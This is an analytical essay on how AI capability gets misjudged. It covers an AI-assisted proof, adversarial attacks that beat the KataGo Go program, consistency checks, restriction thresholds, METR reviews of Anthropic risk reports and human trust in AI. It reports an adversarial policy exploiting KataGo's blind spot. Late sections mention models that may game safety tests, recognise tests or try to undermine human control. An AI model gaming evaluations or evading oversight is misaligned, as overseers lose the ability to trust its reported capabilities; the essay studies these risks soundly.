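The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude together could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. We can't tell from it how often they would succeed with problems of this kind, because nobody has published a list of the ones they tried and couldn't solve.

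It also doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) writes that Alpöge is perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power, and guesses it is some of both.

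Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the result the day after its stock-market debut. He rejects the cynical reading of the timing. His employer makes no difference to the proof, which anybody can check, but proof-checking software can't verify his account of who had which idea. Measuring how much he and Claude each contributed would require giving the same model to mathematicians of different ability, and giving Alpöge different models. Some indirect evidence suggests that current systems can do without an expert's help. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but Torres cites a Quanta report that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. However, those results came from another company's models and mostly involved easier problems.

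People who tried to predict the result from the method did badly. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October he still thought the hypothesis was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050. Zador, who is not a mathematician, thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search. It is too early to be sure of that, since few people have followed the argument and the Lean and Mathlib communities write of its "new ideas". Either way, Tao's forecast was about 24 years too late. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, came closer, but a week before the announcement they still expected a solution in 2035.

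Yudkowsky now predicts from the proof, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He may be right about tasks with a check as strict as Lean's, because a system can practise them millions of times and learn from every result. But the proof is one result in one field, and it is much weaker evidence about tasks without such a check. In Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals, most models agreed with the experts no more often than they would by chance.

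Claude also forecast its own success poorly. When asked for the chance that the hypothesis would be proved within about 40 days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". According to Mowshowitz, Claude later recognised that its biggest error was overlooking that the question itself was a sign that the proof might already exist.

### A champion that amateurs can beat

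Unlike a valid proof, which covers every case of a theorem, a record of wins covers only the opponents an agent has met, so it can mislead. The best-known example is KataGo, the Go program that analysts later used to judge AlphaGo's move 37. By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any person, but that year Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it and described the work in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

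Their program did not learn to play Go well, and amateurs beat it easily. It trained by playing a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It was rewarded for winning and could use KataGo's own network to predict its opponent's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first successful attack used a technicality: it got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. Many Go players objected that this had little to do with Go, and the team then found an attack that avoids this objection. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside while also playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo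 could save the ring for much of this time but behaves as if the ring were safe, and the attacker captures it and wins.

This attack won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, when the program plays its network's first choice, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also won a few per cent of games against two other leading programs, without any training against them.

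KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested that defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by the best new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
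| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve | 81% |
| A network of a different design, trained from scratch | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had seen in training but failed against new ones, some of which were variations on the same ring. The third result suggests that the fault is not specific to one type of network. All these programs learned largely by playing against themselves, and a player that never tries to build such a trap does not learn to escape from it.

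No one could have detected the weakness from KataGo's rating. If a dangerous ring appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary games against equal opponents, and KataGo lost each of those games, its Elo rating would fall by less than a tenth of a point. A tester would have to watch about 30,000 ordinary games for a 95% chance of seeing one such loss, while the attacker produces one in nearly every game.

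Ratings also place all players on a single scale of strength. A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the attacker's results against KataGo would make it by far the best Go player in the world. But amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional, a cycle that no set of three ratings can represent.

KataGo is still strong, and someone who wants good advice about an ordinary position should trust it over any professional. But anyone who plans to bet on it against any opponent needs to know how badly it can play, and that requires a test in which somebody tries hard to make it lose.

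### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, or the result of a Go game to see who won. Neither kind of check is available when an agent judges a position that nobody has played out, or forecasts an event years away. For such cases, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for answers that contradict one another. When two answers do, the evaluator knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct answer.

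Researchers tested whether Leela, a self-taught chess engine, evaluated equivalent positions consistently. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change its value, so the engine should evaluate both versions the same. A position in which a player has only one legal move should also have the same value before and after that move. Leela usually passed these checks, but in a small share of cases it gave equivalent positions very different values, and it sometimes judged one good for one side and the other good for the opponent. A person too weak at chess to evaluate either position can still see that at least one of the values is wrong.

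The forecasting checks used rules of probability and common sense. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. A world record in running can only improve, so forecasts for successive years should never get slower. Some of GPT-4's did. GPT-4 was more consistent than the older GPT-3.5 on most checks, but both often gave sets of probabilities that broke Bayes' rule. Baig and colleagues ran a similar check by swapping the order of two research proposals, and found that this changed the models' judgments.

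A follow-up by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures how serious a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. For each candidate, a trader could sell the forecaster a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, gaining at least $0.20 whoever wins.

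Paleka and colleagues then compared forecasters' consistency with their accuracy on questions whose answers had become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy, because an evaluator can run thousands of consistency checks in a day, while building a record of 50 independent long-range forecasts may take years.

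The correlation may not hold for a forecaster trained to pass the checks. A forecaster that is certain nothing will change never contradicts itself, but it is wrong about everything that does change. Consistency checks can also miss an error that an agent makes every time. KataGo misjudges the fatal ring wherever it appears on the board, so rotating the board would probably not reveal the error. Comparing its valuations throughout a game would work better, because KataGo goes from predicting a win to facing a certain loss within a few moves. But a tester would first need a game in which the ring appears, and producing one took a program trained to beat KataGo.

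## Setting limits on an agent when its capability may be misjudged

The harm from misjudging an AI agent depends on what someone decides as a result, just as the importance of KataGo's weakness depends on what someone uses the program for. A developer has to judge whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as help to design a weapon, while a user has to judge whether it can be trusted with useful work. The more harmful mistake is different in each case, though people often treat both as one question about how capable the agent is.

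| | Evaluator thinks the agent can't do it | Evaluator thinks the agent can do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can do it** | Dangerous task: the developer releases it without safeguards, and it does harm. Useful task: people do work that the agent could have done | Correct judgement |
| **The agent can't do it** | Correct judgement | Dangerous task: the developer restricts a harmless agent. Useful task: people rely on it, and the work is wrong |

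Underestimating an agent's capability is usually worse than overestimating it when the task is dangerous, and the reverse is usually true when the task is useful. Dangerous tasks also need a different standard of success, because a criminal who can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

### When to restrict an agent

Let p be the probability that an agent has a dangerous capability. Let H be the harm of releasing it freely if it does, and B the benefit lost by restricting it if it doesn't. Releasing the agent has an expected cost of p × H, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The developer should therefore restrict it when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

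p > B / (H + B).

If H is 19 and B is 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A developer who is 90% sure that the agent lacks the capability should still restrict it, because the remaining 10% chance is above the threshold. A developer who waits until the capability seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if H and B are equal.

A rule of the same form applies to relying on an agent for useful work. If L is the loss from relying on an incapable agent and G is the benefit lost by doing without a capable one, people should rely on the agent when the probability that it can do the task exceeds L / (L + G). With L at 4 and G at 1, the threshold is 80%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can carry out a laboratory procedure may therefore have good reason both to restrict it and not to depend on it.

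Developers estimate p partly by testing, but tests can miss capabilities because a grader may reject a valid solution, or the agent may lack a tool or hold back. Suppose that p is 20% before a test and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the new probability follows from the same formula as for an undetected Soviet weapon.

| Chance that the test misses the capability | Probability that the agent has it after a clean test | Decision at a 5% threshold |
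|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | Release |
| 20% | 4.8% | Release |
| 30% | 7.0% | Restrict |
| 50% | 11.1% | Restrict |

The developer should restrict the agent if the test's miss rate is above about 21%. If nobody has measured the rate, and the tester thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely, the developer should use the average, 30%, and restrict the agent, even though the true rate may be only 10%.

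The miss rate is hard to measure because few agents have a capability when it is new. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 21%, testers would have to try the test on 13 agents known to have the capability and detect it in all of them. For a much larger harm, with H at 999 and B at 1, the threshold falls to 0.1%, the miss rate has to be below 0.4%, and testers would need about 750 such agents. For harm on that scale, a clean test can justify free release only if the capability was very unlikely before the test.

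### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated as low the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It had previously rated this risk very low. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

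In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

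Their conclusion therefore depends on the capability estimate. One way to see how much this matters is to treat the risk as the product of the probabilities that a model could cause a catastrophe, that it would try, and that safeguards would fail to stop it. The figures below are invented.

| | Risk is low because capability is limited | Risk is low because harmful intent is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
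| The model could do it | 1% | 50% |
| It would try if it could | 20% | 0.4% |
| Safeguards would fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the model certainly could do it | 10% | 0.2% |

Both arguments give the same risk, but underestimating capability can make the actual risk a hundred times as high as the first argument's figure and only twice as high as the second's. METR's position is closer to the first argument. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review did not separately measure what the models could do.

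The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited weakens as models improve. METR (2025) relied partly on this argument when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

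*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The probability that the true figure is above 2 matters more here than whether the estimate of 1.97 is below 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which puts that probability below one half, but it could still be far above 5%. Accepting a probability above 5% may be reasonable, because an early warning threshold includes some margin. Crossing it is not itself a disaster, and being slightly late does less harm than missing a dangerous capability altogether.

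### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

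In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

Suppose that danger begins at 100 on a capability scale and that each new model adds about 5 points. A developer whose current model scores 85 can expect two more models below the threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. If the next model adds 20 instead, it crosses the threshold and the developer loses that time. The developer can still test the model before releasing it, but its staff may already be using it. Such a jump has some precedent, since Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles.

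A test also has to be hard enough to detect a jump in capability. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Extrapolating from a trend is sensible while progress is steady, but it doesn't protect against a break in the trend. A biology test would also fail to establish an upper limit if a model solved nearly all of it.

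The case for Anthropic's judgement is that the company kept other safeguards in place. It released the general version of Mythos 5.1, called Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version, even though it thought the model fell short of CB-2. If it had underestimated the model, the error would therefore have done less harm than if it had removed those safeguards because of the result.

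### Working with an AI one misjudges

Users of AI agents mostly have to decide how carefully to check the work. In August 2026 Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, published a mathematical model of that decision. A worker has C hours. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up, the AI then attempts it, and the worker spends t hours checking and correcting the result. The AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α measures how well scale turns into success at this kind of work. If the AI fails, the worker puts it right with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

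C / (t + t₀) × (1 − e^(−αs − t)).

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows the AI's scale but may be wrong about α, and chooses the amount of checking, t, that would be best if their belief about α were true.

The next table applies this formula to a worker with 100 hours and one hour of set-up per project. It shows the number of successful projects when the worker's value of α is correct, twice the correct value, or half of it.

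| AI's success rate alone | Accurate worker | Worker who overestimates the AI | Worker who underestimates the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

The worker who overestimates the AI does worse when its success rate rises from 20% to 30%. They now believe it succeeds 51% of the time, so checking no longer seems worth the hours and they stop doing it. They complete fewer projects than they would have without AI. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, and they prove that it can occur only when people overestimate the AI. People who underestimate the AI always gain when it improves, but more slowly than they could.

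At the 50% level, though, underestimation is worse. The worker who overestimates the AI loses nothing, because the accurate worker also stops checking, while the worker who underestimates it loses almost five projects to needless checks.

The model probably makes overestimation look less harmful than it is, because it assumes that a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a 2023 case that Qi and Wang mention, an American court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted citations invented by an AI. The model also treats all projects as alike, whereas Vafa and colleagues found that people misjudge which questions an AI model will get wrong. The model is theoretical, and the paper reports no test of it on workers.

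Underestimating an AI can even help an employer. In the model, the firm, not the worker, pays for the AI on every project, so the firm wants fewer projects and more care over each than the worker would choose. A worker who underestimates the AI makes choices closer to what the firm wants.

### Do people abandon algorithms after seeing them err?

Experiments have found both too little trust and too much. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Qi and Wang, found that people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An algorithm's mistakes are a reason to think less of it, but they don't justify switching to a forecaster who makes more mistakes.

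Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people discount algorithms' advice on tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. Filiz and colleagues (2023) found that 71% of participants chose the algorithm for less serious decisions, but 51% did for graver ones. Some of that drop may come from wanting a person to answer for a grave decision, which has little to do with the algorithm's accuracy.

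The opposite finding, automation bias, has a longer history. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed evidence from aviation, medicine and process control, and concluded that even trained experts rely too much on automated systems and miss errors they would otherwise catch. More recent studies have found that wrong AI output can lead radiologists away from correct decisions, and that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the experiment still shows that experienced programmers can misjudge how AI tools affect their own work.

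These results are compatible if people react strongly to the errors they notice and overlook the rest. Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm perform before choosing, but a busy radiologist or programmer may never learn that a particular answer was wrong. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared the two situations directly.

Experience may not correct either overestimation or underestimation. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) point out that people usually find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. Someone who has stopped following it gets little evidence that would change their mind, so underestimation may last longer than overestimation.

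### Margins, access and better tests

Repeating a test with better tools and prompts has the most direct evidence behind it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored much higher on CORE-Bench when only its scaffold changed. In the earlier example, a test with a 30% miss rate left a 7% chance of a dangerous capability. If a second test with the same miss rate also finds nothing, and the two tests miss for unrelated reasons, the combined miss rate falls to 9% and that chance falls to 2.2%, which is low enough for release. If both tests miss the capability for the same reason, the chance stays at 7%.

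A large number of tests is less reassuring when they share a source. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. The following month, Anthropic began giving METR access like an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR's November review suggests that private evidence can change a conclusion, since the public version of the risk report had sounded more certain about the speed of research than the private one.

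Safety margins, which restrict an agent before it seems dangerous, have a clear rationale, but they can also block harmless requests and cost the developer money. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted nearly all biology questions to an older, less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this produced many false positives, and that in August the company cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that cost it commercially. Whether the first margin was too wide depends on how many dangerous questions the old rules stopped and the new ones let through, which the 85% figure doesn't measure.

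Safeguards have miss rates just as tests do, and a margin also fails if the safeguard isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the small AI systems that flag risky requests. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

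Staged access applies different limits to different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In the formula, H is lower and B is higher for a vetted user such as a vaccine laboratory, which is less likely to misuse the model and has more to gain from it. If H and B are both 2 for the laboratory, its threshold is 50%, so a 20% chance of dangerous capability would justify restricting the public but not the laboratory. This argument for staged access is based more on arithmetic than on measured results, and it depends on how reliable the vetting is.

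Estimating capability and intent separately shows which one a conclusion depends on. METR did this in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The summary quoted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* groups the findings under means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance).

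Estimates of motive are the weakest of these at present. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the existing tests. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A developer that can no longer argue that its system is safe because its capability is limited will have to rely more on estimates of motive, or on safeguards that work even if those estimates are wrong.

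For everyday work, the most promising remedy is to show people how accurate the AI is at their own tasks. Qi and Wang find that correcting workers' beliefs about the AI is especially valuable when they overestimate it. Kelly and colleagues' trivia study gives the remedy some support. Feedback made participants overrate the AI much less, but the study measured only beliefs, so it doesn't show how much better people would have worked. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers part of the AI's cost, which makes them take on fewer projects and check each one more carefully. In their model, this can raise profit when the AI is cheap, but as the AI gets more expensive, the firm has to bear more of the cost or workers will stop using it.
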